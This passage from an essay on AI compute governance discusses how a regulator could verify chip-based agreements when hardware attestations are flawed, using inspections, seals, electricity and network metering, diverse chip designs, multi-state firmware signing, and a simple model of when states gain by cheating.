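Imamura argues that nobody with a reason to cheat should have physical access to the machine that issues the certificates, and recommends a neutral host. For reruns, the regulator could use several hosts in different countries. According to the Ritual engineer's review, each additional host makes the result more trustworthy, because one honest host is enough to expose a false result. But it also increases the risk of a leak, since every host receives the training data and the model.

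The regulator could mark its old records as unconfirmed instead of discarding them all, and recheck the most important ones first, such as reports from developers close to a legal limit. A report that matches electricity bills, chip purchases and network records from the same period deserves more trust than one with no supporting evidence.

### Inspectors, seals and meters

While attestations are unreliable, the regulator needs evidence that does not come from the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras and a register of who owns each chip. Their calculation for testing new devices also works for inspections. If inspectors examine one in every 1,000 chips and always recognise tampering, they have a 63% chance of catching an owner who has altered 1,000 chips (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The chance is 1% for an owner who has altered ten chips and nearly 100% for one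 who has altered 16,000.

Inspections are therefore useful against large secret training runs, which need many chips. But they offer little protection against model theft, which may require compromising only a single device, as Aarne and Petrie note.

Petrie and Aarne mention reports that attackers have defeated some of the seals used in nuclear verification. And seals help only against physical attacks. An owner can exploit a firmware flaw without touching the enclosure, so inspectors have to look for signs of what the chips are doing.

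Electricity use is one sign of whether chips are running. If each chip and its share of the server draw about a kilowatt, 16,000 chips need about 16 megawatts. An owner who claimed to have switched them off pending an update would have trouble explaining that much power use. But a regulator cannot easily tell from a meter whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving an approved one.

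Network measurements can help a regulator check what a developer says about its use of a data centre. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, a developer claims to use 80% of a data centre to serve customers and 20% for training, when the whole site is training one model. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so monitoring those connections could expose the lie. It might not expose a developer who divides one long run into several and presents them as unrelated.

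All these measures work best if the regulator installs them before it needs them, because it needs earlier readings as a baseline and cannot seal or meter thousands of data centres in the week after a disclosure. The drawback is that owners would pay for cameras, meters and visits even in years when the chips' attestations were sound, and one reason for using attestation was to avoid such intrusion.

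### Mixing chip designs

A single flaw can affect every chip only if all the chips share the flawed component. If three unrelated designs each made up a third of the fleet, one flaw would affect about 3.3 million chips. The regulator could keep receiving reliable attestations from the rest, and important work could move to them. But the regulator would also have three designs to understand and probably three times as many recoveries to manage, so the total number of unreliable chip-days might not fall, though they would not all come at once.

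Aarne and Petrie describe a different kind of variety, in which each device contains two security processors from rival groups of states. Both processors follow the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. An attacker would need to defeat both. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Recovery would need more care, because patching one processor before the other could make their outputs differ and lock a device that no one had tampered with.

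*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each of which checks for authorisation. This would make physical tampering much harder, because an attacker could no longer disable one critical part. But if the blocks share a design, repeating them does not protect against a logical error, because every block would contain it. The error may also be in circuitry that no update can change.

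Shared open-source components involve a similar trade-off. Aarne and Petrie favour them because experts from every country can examine them, which should reduce the number of flaws. But if several manufacturers adopt the same component, any remaining flaw will affect all their chips.

### When a state refuses

A foreign state might have a legitimate reason to refuse the update, because it is new firmware, possibly from a rival country, for chips that the state's economy depends on. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might hide functions in the security system to sabotage each other's chips. If the source code is public and anyone can reproduce the firmware from it, the state can check the update for itself. The state's experts would need time to do this, so the regulator could accept extra inspections from the state in the meantime.

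If every major state must sign each update, a state that is exploiting the flaw might also block the fix for everyone by withholding its signature. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. With five signatories, a security fix might need only four signatures, so that no single state could block it. But four states could then force firmware on the fifth by labelling it a security fix.

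Expiring firmware puts pressure on everyone to agree, but a state could also exploit it against the others. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that frees its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign any update, so that the other states' chips lock when their firmware expires. They propose letting some of the signatories extend the old version. After a security flaw is discovered, however, an extension keeps the vulnerable firmware in use, and a small group could secretly sign one for its own data centres.

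Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on verification alone might withstand such a failure better than agreements whose rules the chips enforce. If one side detects the other cheating, it can respond immediately because its own chips don't enforce the rules. But both sides then have large numbers of unrestricted chips, and the agreement could collapse into a race very quickly.

They use a simple model to estimate when cheating pays. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to a state, and winning an AI race is worth W. If the agreement fails, the race ends in catastrophe with probability c. Otherwise, the state that cheated first wins with probability p. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, so cheating pays if

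W × (1 − c) × p > 1

With their example values of W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the state does better by cheating only if p is above about 0.74. Suppose reliable attestation would reveal cheating early enough to keep p at 0.6. The left side is then 0.81, so the state does better by staying. If a flaw lets it cheat unnoticed for several months and raises p to 0.8, the left side becomes 1.08 and the state does better by cheating.

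The numbers are illustrative, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic. But the model gives the regulator a reason to have its meters, inspectors and reruns ready in advance. If these tools can reveal cheating soon enough to bring p back below 0.74, the state has no reason to leave the agreement while the chips are repaired.
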